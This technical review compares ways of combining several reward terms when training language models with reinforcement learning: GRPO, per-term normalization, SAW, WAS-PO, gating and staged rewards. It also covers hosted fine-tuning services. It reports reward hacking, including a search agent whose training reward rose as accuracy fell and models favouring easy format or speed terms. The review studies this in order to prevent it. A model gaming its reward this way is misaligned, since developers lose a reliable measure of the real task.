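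When Joarder and colleagues added the two rewards before normalizing, accuracy fell. They found that self-certainty contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward, which therefore had almost no effect. This is more direct evidence than accuracy because it measures how strongly each reward pushes the model. A model can raise its certainty by writing short, predictable text, and when trained on self-certainty alone, the model fell back on templates of about 100 tokens.

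Per-term normalization alone corrected the imbalance, but the model still degenerated around step 240. Joarder and colleagues then added a penalty on the 2% of tokens most responsible for reducing the variety of the model's output. With both changes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept about 89% of its best accuracy on school word problems at step 340, while models trained on a single self-generated reward fell to zero. Because it combines both changes, this result doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. The relevant comparison is between summing the rewards before normalizing and normalizing each one before summing.

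### Leftover fluctuations

Per-term normalization divides each term by its own spread, so it scales a nearly saturated term's leftover noise up to full size in every group. GRPO does this only when no other term varies.

He and colleagues illustrate the problem with four rollouts and two equally weighted terms. The scores below match the advantages in their example. On the nearly saturated term, rollout 1 scores slightly below the group's average, rollout 2 scores above it by the same amount, and the other two score exactly the average. These differences are noise. On the term the model is still learning, only rollout 1 scores above zero, so it is the one worth reinforcing. That success is faint in one case, worth 0.04 against noise of ±0.03, and clear in the other, worth 0.5 against noise of ±0.05.

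| Rollout | GRPO, faint success | GRPO, clear success | Per-term normalization, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real success) | 0 | +1.72 | +0.32 |
| 2 (lucky noise) | +1.63 | −0.40 | +0.84 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.82 | −0.66 | −0.58 |

GRPO goes wrong only when the noise is about as large as the signal. Per-term normalization goes wrong in both cases because it discards the size of the differences. The noise on rollout 2 becomes +1.41, and the real success on rollout 1 becomes +1.73. After the trainer adds each rollout's penalty on the other term, rollout 2, which was only lucky, has the higher total.

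The problem is much smaller for a yes-or-no term with an exact checker, because the checker adds no scoring noise. If one answer in a group breaks the format, for example, the failure is real. Leftover noise is a danger with continuous scores, especially when a second model produces them.

### Weights that follow the relative spread

He and colleagues propose a remedy called SAW, for Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting. At every step, the trainer calculates each term's coefficient of variation over the whole batch, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and sets the term's weight to its share of the total:

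$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_j \text{CV}_j}$$

In the faint case above, if the saturated term averages about 1 and every group is similar, its coefficient is 0.02 and the other term's is 1.73. The weights become about 1% and 99%, and rollout 1 gets the largest advantage under either normalization. SAW can apply its weights to the raw scores before GRPO or to the normalized scores after the per-term step. Developers can also multiply these automatic weights by their own priority weights.

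For a yes-or-no term, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows as the pass rate $p$ falls, so the rule gives the most weight to the term the model satisfies least often. With pass rates of 2% for correctness and 30% for format, it would give correctness 82% of the weight and format 18%, without any tuning. But with GRPO, those weights still cancel in every group where only format varies, unless the trainer normalizes each term separately. The rule would also give nearly all the weight to a term that the model can almost never satisfy.

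He and colleagues tested SAW on tool calling, where it had to speed up the format term rather than hold it back. Under GRPO with SAW, the format score rose sharply once correctness levelled off and reached its plateau earlier than under GRPO alone, while correctness improved at about the same pace. Changing the weights therefore changed when the model learned the format term, but had little effect on test accuracy.

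| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | Per-term | Per-term with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |

The gains range from 0.1 to 1.0 points. The figures average four rounds of testing rather than four training runs, so they don't measure the variation between training runs, which could easily be as large as the gains.

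They also trained the 1.5B model to summarize forum posts, with a judge scoring quality and conciseness out of 10 each. GRPO scored 18.20 out of 20 in total. Adding SAW raised the total to 18.80, as did switching to per-term normalization, and doing both raised it to 19.07. Quality and conciseness both improved. The same judge scored the summaries in training and testing, so part of the gain could come from the model learning what that judge scores highly.

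He and colleagues compared SAW with a method that measures each term's gradient at every step and shifts weight towards terms whose gradients agree with the overall direction. SAW matched or slightly beat the gradient method's overall scores. It added less than 3% to the time per step, compared with 159% to 189% for the gradient method.

The noise explanation fits summarization better than tool calling. A judge's scores fluctuate, but a program grades tool calls against known answers, so the remaining differences in correctness are real errors. When SAW reduces the weight on correctness in tool calling, it removes useful information along with any distraction. Accuracy didn't suffer, perhaps because correctness had already stopped improving.

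### Removing the correlation between terms

Olaleye and colleagues tested a more elaborate remedy, WAS-PO, which adjusts the weights for the variation that terms share. The trainer normalizes each term over the whole batch, estimates the terms' correlation matrix $\Sigma$, and multiplies the normalized scores by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ before applying the weights. This multiplication, called whitening, makes the terms uncorrelated.

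Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on tool calling with an accuracy term weighted 1.0 and secondary terms weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The secondary terms counted only if accuracy was above zero. The training reward is the weighted sum averaged over all 500 steps, so it can't be compared between rows. Held-out accuracy was measured on prompts that the model hadn't seen.

| Terms | Training reward, per-term | Training reward, WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy, per-term | Held-out accuracy, WAS-PO |
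|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.985 | 0.970 | 47.4% | 45.7% |
| Three | 1.089 | 1.130 | 44.6% | 43.8% |
| Four | 1.257 | 1.306 | 51.6% | 48.6% |

With three or four terms, WAS-PO earned a higher training reward in all ten paired runs. Held-out accuracy never improved, and with four terms it was 3 points lower. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend the method for raising accuracy.

WAS-PO adds whitening to GDPO and normalizes over the batch instead of the group. Olaleye and colleagues ran a control without whitening, but only with two terms and three seeds. It scored 0.965, against 0.972 for WAS-PO on the same seeds, which is about the difference between two repeats of the same run. This weakly suggests that batch normalization, not whitening, caused the two-term deficit. With three and four terms, it is unknown which change raised the training reward. The length term, whose scores lay between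 0.61 and 0.76, may explain the increase. When all four answers in a group passed the accuracy condition, per-term normalization within the group enlarged these slight differences to full size, as in the four-rollout example, while normalization over the batch did not.

Whitening can also reverse a term's sign. With weights $a > b$, the lighter term receives a negative weight whenever the correlation between the two terms exceeds

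$$\rho^* = \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, whitening makes the smaller weight negative once the correlation between the two scores exceeds 0.55. Olaleye and colleagues observed this reversal on school word problems. Their format term rewarded an answer in a fixed phrase or a box, but only if the answer was correct, so the format and correctness scores had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. At that correlation, whitening turns the weights of 1.0 for correctness and 0.3 for format into 2.94 and −2.01. A correct answer without the format then earns more than a correct answer with it. The grader would accept the last number in any answer, so the model could drop the format without losing accuracy.

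The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under ordinary per-term normalization, both scores rose to 0.86. The reversal continued after the correlation fell below the threshold, because the trainer used a slowly moving average of the correlation. The correlation was about 0.41 by step 50, but the average couldn't fall below the threshold before about step 58. The format score was still low 440 steps later, which suggests that a term can have trouble recovering from an early push in the wrong direction.

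This run failed as a remedy, but it is an unusually clear test of the theory. The developers gave format a positive nominal weight, but the algebra predicted a negative effective weight, and the model unlearned the format.

### Whether equal scaling dilutes correctness

Verma raises a different objection in chapter 45 of *What Broke & Why*. He trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching over several turns. The five terms of his reward scored the answer's overlap with the correct answer, how well the evidence supported the model's answer, cost, redundancy and the number of actions. He tried four versions that normalized the terms separately, and none did as well as his earlier recipe, which added them into a single gated score. The first, a plain version with five terms, failed. The second was unstable, the third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the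 fourth learned nothing in about 250 steps. He concludes that equal scaling diluted the signal from correctness.

These are one practitioner's small runs on one model and one task, and the chapter gives no accuracy figures for the failed versions. Verma also calls his method GDPO, but says it is not the one by Liu and colleagues, although both begin by normalizing each term within the group. The baseline also differed in ways other than normalization. It counted the behaviour scores only to the extent that the answer was correct, and it limited the update on tokens that were making the model's output less varied.

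The objection is still arithmetically plausible. If five terms are uncorrelated and equally weighted, correctness has a correlation of only 0.45 with the normalized sum, compared with 0.71 for two terms. Verma adds that the terms' gradients partly cancelled because the terms moved together, but this can't be the whole explanation, since terms that rise together reinforce each other. Gradients cancel only when terms oppose each other, as correctness and low cost can, since a thorough search costs more. If correctness has a correlation of 0.5 with the evidence score and −0.5 with each of the three economy scores, its covariance with the equally weighted sum is $1 + 0.5 - 1.5 = 0$, and the average update doesn't favour correct answers.

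Per-term normalization doesn't require equal weights. A developer can put 0.9 on correctness after normalizing, and correctness then keeps a positive covariance with the sum however the terms are correlated, because the remaining weights add up to only 0.1. Pass rates fell when Liu and colleagues added a third coding term, which is consistent with Verma's results, but both results might have been different with more weight on correctness. Verma limits his conclusion to tasks like his and says the method may work where the terms are independent.

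### How much of the imbalance comes from normalization

The trials support two parts of the theory. Summing the terms before normalizing can let one with a large scale or spread dominate, as the gradient measurements of Joarder and colleagues and the captioning results of Ye and colleagues show. Effective weights also govern what the model learns, and can even reverse a term. But for exact yes-or-no terms, the most common kind of easy term, changing the normalization has made little difference to accuracy. It also didn't remove the easy term's early lead in the mathematics runs, so GRPO's division alone can't explain that lead. The order in which the model learns the terms is still better explained by their starting pass rates and by how easily one habit satisfies a term on every prompt.

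Even the comparison between GDPO and GRPO changes two things, because GDPO both normalizes each reward separately and adds the batch step. The comparison lacks a control that uses Mistral's rule for Magistral, which sums the rewards first and divides by a standard deviation for the whole batch. If that rule performed as well as GDPO, most of the benefit would come from no longer dividing by each group's standard deviation.

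Liu, He, Ye and their colleagues compared the two normalization rules mainly at equal weights, where the calculation predicts only a modest difference. The clearest test would train the same model under both rules with weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on an easy, ungated format term, then again with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The change should barely affect GRPO, but under per-term normalization it should make the model learn format about ten times more slowly.

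## Trials of gated, multiplied and staged rewards

Per-term normalization changes how much an easy term counts, but a wrong answer can still earn points for being short or well formatted. Gating removes those points by counting one term only when another, usually correctness, is satisfied. In most trials so far, gating protected correctness better than adjusting the weights did. However, a model that is rarely right gets little reward to learn from under gating.

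### Forms of gating

The simplest form is a threshold gate, which Liu and colleagues use to make an easy term depend on a hard one. If $e$ is the easy term's score and $h$ the hard term's, the gated score is

$$e_{\text{gated}} = e \times \mathbb{1}[h \ge t]$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}[h \ge t]$ is 1 when the hard score reaches a threshold $t$ that the developer chooses, and 0 when it doesn't. In the running example, let $c$ and $f$ stand for the 0-or-1 scores on correctness and format. The gated reward is then

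$$R = c\,(0.9 + 0.1f)$$

A correct answer scores 0.9 or 1.0 and every wrong answer scores 0.

In the earlier group of eight wrong answers, four were well formatted. Under the plain sum, those four scored 0.1 and the others scored 0, and GRPO turned that difference into advantages of +1 and −1. Under the gate, all eight score 0, which is the group's mean, so their advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the model.

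A smooth gate suits a correctness score $s$ that gives partial credit. The trainer multiplies the weighted sum of the other terms, $a$, by a factor $g(s)$ that grows with correctness, so the total reward is $R = s + g(s)\,a$.

A multiplied reward is the product of its terms' scores. If every score is 0 or 1, the product is 1 when the answer satisfies every term and 0 otherwise. Nominal weights don't change the balance between terms in a pure product, because a constant in front of one factor rescales the whole reward. Apple's language reward, which multiplies correctness by a bonus factor, works as a threshold gate because its correctness score is 0 or 1.

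A staged reward changes during training. The trainer uses one reward until step $T$ and another afterwards:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} R_{\text{early}} & \text{if } t < T \\ R_{\text{late}} & \text{if } t \ge T \end{cases}$$

The table compares three of these rewards at starting pass rates of 2% for correctness and 30% for format. The pushes assume independent terms, large groups and no division by the standard deviation. The last column gives the share of groups of eight in which the rewards differ at all.

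| Reward | Push on correctness | Push on format | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, $0.9c + 0.1f$ | 0.018 | 0.021 | 95% |
| Threshold gate, $c\,(0.9 + 0.1f)$ | 0.018 | 0.0004 | 15% |
| Conjunction, $c \times f$ | 0.006 | 0.004 | 5% |

The threshold gate barely changes the push on correctness but cuts the push on format to a fiftieth, because format now counts only in the 2% of answers that are right. The push on format grows as the model gets more answers right. The conjunction also weakens the push on correctness, because a right answer gets no reward if its format is wrong, and the format is wrong 70% of the time.

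GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't cancel the gate's effect early in training. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it scored 0.9 or 1.0, so the group gives no training signal about format on average. Only groups with at least two correct answers give that signal, and they make up about 1% of groups. Late in training the gate stops mattering. When all eight answers are correct and four are well formatted, GRPO gives advantages of ±1 with or without the gate.

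The direction of the gate also matters. Mistral's reward for Magistral gives credit for correctness only if the format is right. In the running example, that order would make the reward $f\,(0.1 + 0.9c)$, with a push of 0.025 on format and only 0.005 on correctness. It would favour the easy term even more than the plain sum does.

### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

In their mathematics runs, Liu and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with a threshold gate on the length term. An answer of up to 4,000 tokens earned the length point only if it was also correct. Both terms kept a weight of 1.

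With the gate, the length score no longer shot up at the start, and correctness dipped only slightly before recovering. The gated GRPO model reached 53.3% accuracy on AIME, compared with 50.2% without the gate, and 29.2% of its answers ran over the limit. The gated model trained with per-term normalization reached 57.7%, compared with 53.1% without the gate, and 12.3% of its answers ran over. Only this last gated model beat the untrained model, which scored 55.4%, and the 2.3-point difference is within sampling error.

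The gate changes what the reward asks for. A short answer that is right with probability $P_{\text{short}}$ now earns $(1+w)P_{\text{short}}$ on average, where $w$ is the weight on length, and a long one earns $P_{\text{long}}$. The long answer therefore pays better if

$$\frac{P_{\text{long}}}{P_{\text{short}}} > 1 + w$$

Without the gate, a long answer has a higher expected reward than a short one only if its probability of being correct is higher by more than the length weight $w$. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 10% of the time with a short answer and 30% of the time with a long one. Without the gate, the short answer has the higher expected reward even at $w = 0.25$, by 0.35 to 0.30. With the gate, the long answer has the higher expected reward even at $w = 1$, by 0.30 to 0.20.

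This fits the results, in which GRPO's answers ran over the limit on 29.2% of AIME attempts but only 2.7% of attempts at the easier MATH questions. A wrong answer also scores 0 at any length, so the reward doesn't discourage long wrong answers. That may not suit a developer who mainly wants to save computing time.

The inequality shows that conditioning the easy term on the hard one doesn't guarantee that the model will maximize the hard one first, although Liu and colleagues write that it does. At a weight of 1, shortening an answer raises the expected reward from 0.8 to 1.2 even if it cuts the chance of being right from 80% to 60%.

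They then repeated the gated run with smaller weights on length. "Average" is the accuracy averaged over all five mathematics tests.

| Length weight | GRPO: AIME accuracy | GRPO: AIME over limit | GRPO: average | Per-term: AIME accuracy | Per-term: AIME over limit | Per-term: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 70.0% | 56.0% | 31.9% | 70.4% |
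| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 70.4% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 70.8% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 70.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 71.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the weights behave more predictably with the gate. This holds under GRPO, where each cut in the weight raised the share of AIME answers over the length limit by 5 to 9 percentage points. Without the gate, cutting the weight had little effect until it reached 0.25. The gated results are less regular with per-term normalization, where the over-length share jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first cut and then hardly changed.

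Gating alone did little for accuracy under GRPO, which averaged 68.3% at a weight of 1 with and without the gate. The ungated run with a weight of 0.25 matched the gated run's 53.3% on AIME with only 4.9% of answers over the limit, so lowering the weight without adding the gate was the better choice there. Gating helped when Liu and colleagues also lowered the weight to 0.25, where GRPO averaged 70.6% with the gate and 68.8% without it. Accuracy with the gate kept rising as the weight fell, which suggests that the length term still reduced accuracy somewhat. Each setting seems to have had only one run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

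### A search agent with a rising reward and falling accuracy

Verma trained a four-billion-parameter search agent on one or a few GPUs. He used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of changing all the model's parameters.

The reward in chapters 30 and 31 was a sum of five terms. It added points for overlap with the correct answer (F1) and for using the retrieved evidence, and subtracted points for search cost, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. At step 500, the agent answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with answers growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

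Verma says the model searched a lot to collect points for good behaviour, but in his log at step 1,000 the agent made about one query per question and scored about 88% for using the evidence. This suggests a different shortcut. Searching once and repeating the passage's wording in the answer would earn the evidence points while keeping the search and repetition penalties low.

His repair was a smooth gate on the other four terms:

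$$R = \text{F1} + \text{F1}\cdot\sigma(\text{F1})\cdot a, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $a$ is the weighted evidence score minus the weighted penalties. The factor $\text{F1}\cdot\sigma(\text{F1})$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.05 at an F1 of 0.1, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1. Verma preferred it to a hard 0-or-1 gate because an almost-right answer still gets some credit for using the evidence. But the gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so an agent that fails a question after ten pointless searches isn't penalized for the searches.

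According to Verma, the reward hacking stopped, and he built his best agents on this design. His later runs, each with one part of the recipe removed, support the more modest claim that the extra terms helped prevent collapse and the gate improved the result. Without the gate, the agent did worse but did not collapse. With F1 as the only term, it issued many useless searches and collapsed, and Verma stopped that run at about step 600.

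Verma also argues that tuning the weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere, but he reports no weight sweep. He had stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation when he first repaired the agent's training. If the five-term runs kept that change, reducing the weights on the behaviour terms should have had a proportionate effect, so a sweep would have been informative.

The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Two evaluations of Verma's best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and he hasn't found out why they differ. That gap is slightly larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. The direction of the fall is more believable than its size, especially since the run later collapsed altogether.

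### Correct code and fast code

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made the most complete comparison of reward forms in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, which tested ways to train models to write programs that are both correct and fast. Speed alone is the easier target, since a program that does almost nothing runs quickly. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for 10,000 steps on about 1,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, changing only the reward between runs.

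The conjunction rewarded a program only if it was correct and ranked among the fastest 30% compared with human solutions. The gated reward gave −1 to wrong code and gave correct code a higher reward if it was fast. The sum added a speed score to a correctness score, so fast but wrong code earned partial credit. The multitask version treated the two objectives as separate tasks and trained on them jointly. The table shows the share of generated programs that met each standard on 302 test problems.

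| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Conjunction | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Gated | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Sum | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Multitask | 30.3% | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sum reduced correctness by 11 points, while the gate and the conjunction left it essentially unchanged. The model learned to write faster programs under all three. Among the correct programs, about 42% were in the fastest 30% under the sum and 41% under the conjunction, compared with 20% for the model trained on correctness alone. In a second set of runs, which measured speed by a time limit instead of a ranking, the sum again produced fewer correct programs than the conjunction, 39.1% compared with 46.9%.

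Group normalization can't explain the damage from the summed reward, because Chambon and colleagues subtracted the group's mean but did not divide by its standard deviation. Giving credit to fast but wrong programs was enough to cause the damage. Runs with speed as the only reward term ended with no correct programs.

They also varied the weights inside the gate, giving correctness 50%, 66% and 75% of the reward's range. The share of correct programs was 47.6%, 47.1% and 46.4%, and the share that were both correct and in the fastest 30% was 12.7%, 10.7% and 10.4%. Once the gate was in place, extra weight on correctness made the programs slower without making more of them correct. These versions scored speed on a continuous scale. A yes-or-no speed score worked better, probably because it filtered out some of the timing noise.

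With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the conjunction led to fewer correct programs (55.7%) than correctness alone (60.0%) or a gated reward (59.6%). The conjunction gives a correct but slow program the same reward as a wrong one, so it discards part of the correctness signal. However, it produced more programs that were both correct and in the fastest half, 39.6% compared with 36.3% for the gated reward.

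These rewards were sparse. With the yes-or-no versions, 40% to 50% of groups had identical rewards at the start of training, which gave the model nothing to learn from. Chambon and colleagues therefore used more rollouts per problem and larger batches. Some stricter versions, which set a separate time limit for each test, produced so many such groups that the researchers stopped the runs at 5,000 steps. At that step, 31% to 36% of those models' programs were correct, compared with 41% to 43% for similar runs.

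### All-or-nothing rewards across languages

Sparsity is a bigger problem when the model starts out weak, as it often does in languages other than English. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, trained models to solve mathematics problems while reasoning in the language of the question. Their method, LANG, uses a conjunction of three checks:

$$R = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{right language} \wedge \text{right format} \wedge \text{correct answer}\big]$$

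The reward is 1 if the answer passes all three checks and 0 otherwise, so a model gets no reward for a wrong answer in Thai or a correct one in English.

On MMATH, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B answered 21.0% of Chinese questions correctly and in the right language, but only 0.5% of Thai ones. If every question had the average rate, about 85% of groups of eight sampled answers would contain at least one rewarded answer in Chinese, compared with about 4% in Thai. A reward that requires both correctness and the right language would therefore train the model in Chinese but hardly at all in Thai.

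Fan and colleagues made success more common by changing the prompts rather than the reward. After a short round of supervised training, they added a worked solution in the question's language to each prompt as a hint, then gradually shortened it to nothing over training. They stopped giving hints to each group of languages once enough prompts produced at least one answer with a positive advantage, so weaker languages kept them for longer. In a pilot run with hints that never shrank, the model earned more reward than one trained with ordinary GRPO but did worse on the test, where it had no hints, and its answers became repetitive.

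The table gives the share of MMATH questions that each model answered correctly in the right language.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO, format and correctness only | GRPO with a language reward | LANG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.6% | 7.3% | 16.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 3.3% | 26.3% | 28.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement over ordinary GRPO comes from having any reward for the language, and LANG adds another 1 to 2 points. Because LANG also uses hints, we can't tell from this gain whether a conjunction works better than a sum. The results do show that a model can learn from an all-or-nothing reward when something else makes success frequent enough.

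### From a permissive reward to a strict one

Another way to handle sparse rewards is to begin with a sum and switch to a stricter reward later. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, did this to train an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to reason in Japanese. The model had already had extra training on Japanese text.

After a supervised warm-up on Japanese reasoning, the first reward added separate points for using the thinking tags, reasoning in Japanese and answering correctly. Within a few hundred steps, the model reasoned in Japanese every time. It followed the format but still didn't answer reliably, the order one would expect from an ungated sum. Jinnai then switched to a reward that required the answer to be both boxed and correct. The average reward started below zero because the new rule rejected answers that the old one had accepted, but it then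 recovered.

The finished model reasoned in Japanese on every test, even when the instructions were in English. It was competitive with models that reason in English on most English-language tests but trailed them on several Japanese ones.

Jinnai credits the permissive stage with supplying a signal that the strict reward lacked, but the evidence is stronger for the supervised warm-up. Without the warm-up, the permissive reward did not vary within 58% of training batches on average, with a peak of 78%. With it, the share stayed below 7%. A sum of easy terms can therefore be as uninformative as a gate if the model's answers all earn the same points. Jinnai didn't report a run that went straight from the warm-up to the strict reward, so the separate contribution of the permissive stage is unknown.

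The permissive reward also failed on the original Qwen3-8B, which hadn't had the extra Japanese training. After 15,000 steps with the language reward, the model used Japanese in only 6 of 192 sampled reasoning traces, the same number as at step 4,000, and only when the task asked for it. The early stage can strengthen a behaviour the model already shows but can't create a missing one.

A model can also keep habits it learned from early reward terms. About 85% of the finished model's reasoning traces began with a check of whether it was permitted to solve this kind of question. Jinnai suspects the cause was the format term, which required at least ten tokens of reasoning. A stock opening sentence easily met that minimum, and the model kept using it after the switch to the strict reward.

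### When to start with an ungated format term

How much gating hinders training depends on how often the model is right. At a 2% pass rate, the threshold gate leaves 85% of groups of eight with no signal. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward for format, length or language either, however long it trains. Verma warns of the same problem with his smooth gate and recommends supervised training, partial credit or easier problems before gating any reward.

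When every answer in a group is wrong, a threshold gate stops the other reward terms from training the model until a group contains a correct answer. This loses no information about correctness, since a group of wrong answers contains none. It helps when a guess can satisfy a length term or an empty program can satisfy a speed term.

Format is different when the grader reads only answers in the required layout, because correct answers in any other layout earn nothing. The reward then requires both correctness and format, whether or not the developer intended this. In the running example, 0.6% of answers meet both requirements, and about 5% of groups of eight contain at least one such answer. If the model first learns to use the format 95% of the time and its accuracy stays at 2%, the share of rewarded answers rises to 1.9%, and about 14% of groups contain at least one. In this case it is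 better to start with an ungated format term, because each gain in format lets the grader find more of the correct answers.

The condition that accuracy stays at 2% matters, because in the earlier four-way calculation a format term with the same weight as correctness drove the share of correct answers below 1%. Apple's preliminary runs failed in a similar way. With a format weight of 0.1, the calculated share rose throughout. A small weight therefore makes sense, with a rule that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so that the small weight keeps its effect. Supplying the opening tag in the prompt is safer still, because it raises the format pass rate without rewarding wrong answers.

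## Customer-written graders in hosted fine-tuning services

The researchers who tested gates and normalization rules controlled the whole training process, but a customer of a reinforcement fine-tuning service controls much less of it. The customer uploads prompts and a grader, and the provider trains its own model on the grader's scores with an update rule that the customer can't change. The reward formula is therefore the customer's main way to keep training from optimizing an easy term first.

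### Which services are open

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. But OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists only one supported model, the small reasoning model o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026. By November, OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini among its upcoming shutdowns. The remaining customers therefore probably have no model left to train with reinforcement fine-tuning, though OpenAI doesn't state this explicitly in its notices.

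Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on Foundry, its AI cloud platform. *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry* (Muralidharan, 2025) announced the service for all customers in September 2025. It was still open for o4-mini in spring 2026, and in May Microsoft moved GPT-5 from a private preview to "gated" availability. Microsoft retires models on its own schedule, so OpenAI's shutdown dates don't determine how long the service will remain available. In June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4.1 in October, three months before OpenAI's date.

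Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers reinforcement fine-tuning through its model service, Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Smaller companies sell similar services. In Seekr's SeekrFlow, for example, customers build the reward from one or more graders, according to *GRPO fine-tuning*.

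### How customers combine scores

OpenAI and Microsoft use the same design, called a multigrader. The customer defines several graders, such as an exact text match, a similarity score or a second model acting as judge, and writes an arithmetic formula that combines their scores. OpenAI's *Graders* allows addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers, plus functions such as minimum, maximum and rounding down. The formula has no "if", but the customer can build a gate by multiplying scores. In OpenAI's main example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy, and the formula gives 0.5 to the correct label and 0.5 to the quality of the explanation.

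Some text-similarity and model graders also have a pass threshold, but a customer who wants a gate should write it into the formula. In OpenAI's example of extracting a name and an email address, the name grader has a threshold of 0.9, and OpenAI says its score still ranges from 0 to 1 in the formula.

Both companies also accept a Python function of up to 256 kilobytes, which can contain any rule but has no network access. Amazon leaves the weights and the combination of scores entirely to the customer's code, which runs on its Lambda service. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* describes a format in which the code returns one total score for training and, optionally, a list of named scores such as accuracy and policy compliance.

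These interfaces rule out some remedies researchers have tried. Per-term normalization needs the scores of all the answers to a prompt, but OpenAI's Python function receives one answer at a time. According to *How to build effective reward functions with AWS Lambda*, an AWS post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, one of Amazon's training options sends 64 answers per call by default and another evaluates them individually. The post doesn't guarantee that a call contains all the answers to a prompt. Gating needs only the scores of a single answer, so it works on all these services.

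### What the providers disclose about training

OpenAI says that its service samples several answers per prompt and applies "policy-gradient updates", but it doesn't name the algorithm or describe any normalization. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* doesn't name an algorithm either. AWS says that Bedrock uses GRPO, but doesn't specify in its guide whether Bedrock divides by the group's standard deviation or how many answers it samples per prompt.

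Customers of any of the three services therefore can't know the effective weights. Findings about GRPO apply to OpenAI and Microsoft only by analogy. Bedrock's algorithm is known, but the missing detail matters a great deal because dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the effect of a small nominal weight.

HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, another republished AWS post, recommends that customers with unstable rewards standardize them to zero mean and unit variance within every batch. This advice doesn't show what Bedrock does to the scores it receives.

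The customer controls how the total reward ranks the answers to a prompt. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and normalization over a batch all preserve this ranking, because subtracting a baseline and dividing by a positive number can't change it. The ranking is therefore the safest thing to design when the algorithm is unknown.

### Recognizing an easy term in the curves

Suppose a customer's formula is 0.4 × correctness + 0.3 × format + 0.3 × required keywords, with each term scored 0 or 1. Before training, 10% of answers are correct, 40% have the right format and 50% contain the keywords. The table shows two possible outcomes of training.

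| | Correctness | Format | Keywords | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.31 |
| Easy terms absorb the training | 10% | 95% | 95% | 0.61 |
| The model learns the task | 60% | 60% | 63% | 0.61 |

The total reward nearly doubles in both cases. Under this formula, a total of $T$ guarantees only that the share of correct answers is at least $(T-0.6)/0.4$, so a total of 0.61 is compatible with any share from 2.5% to 100%. Plotting each term separately distinguishes the two cases. If the total, format and keyword curves rise while the correctness curve stays flat or falls, training is improving the easy terms instead of correctness.

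A customer can estimate the risk before paying for a job. Microsoft (2026) recommends a baseline test on 10 to 100 samples, which gives rough starting pass rates. Multiplying each weight by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate, gives starting pushes of 0.036 for correctness, 0.072 for format and 0.075 for keywords. Ten samples are too few for this estimate, since a 10% pass rate would mean one correct answer.

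OpenAI's service makes the diagnosis easiest. It reports average training and validation rewards for each grader in a multigrader and plots them in their own graph below the total. OpenAI says these curves can show whether the model is "overfitting to one grader or another". A customer who puts every check into one Python function would get only one curve, so it is better to keep the graders separate and let the formula combine them.

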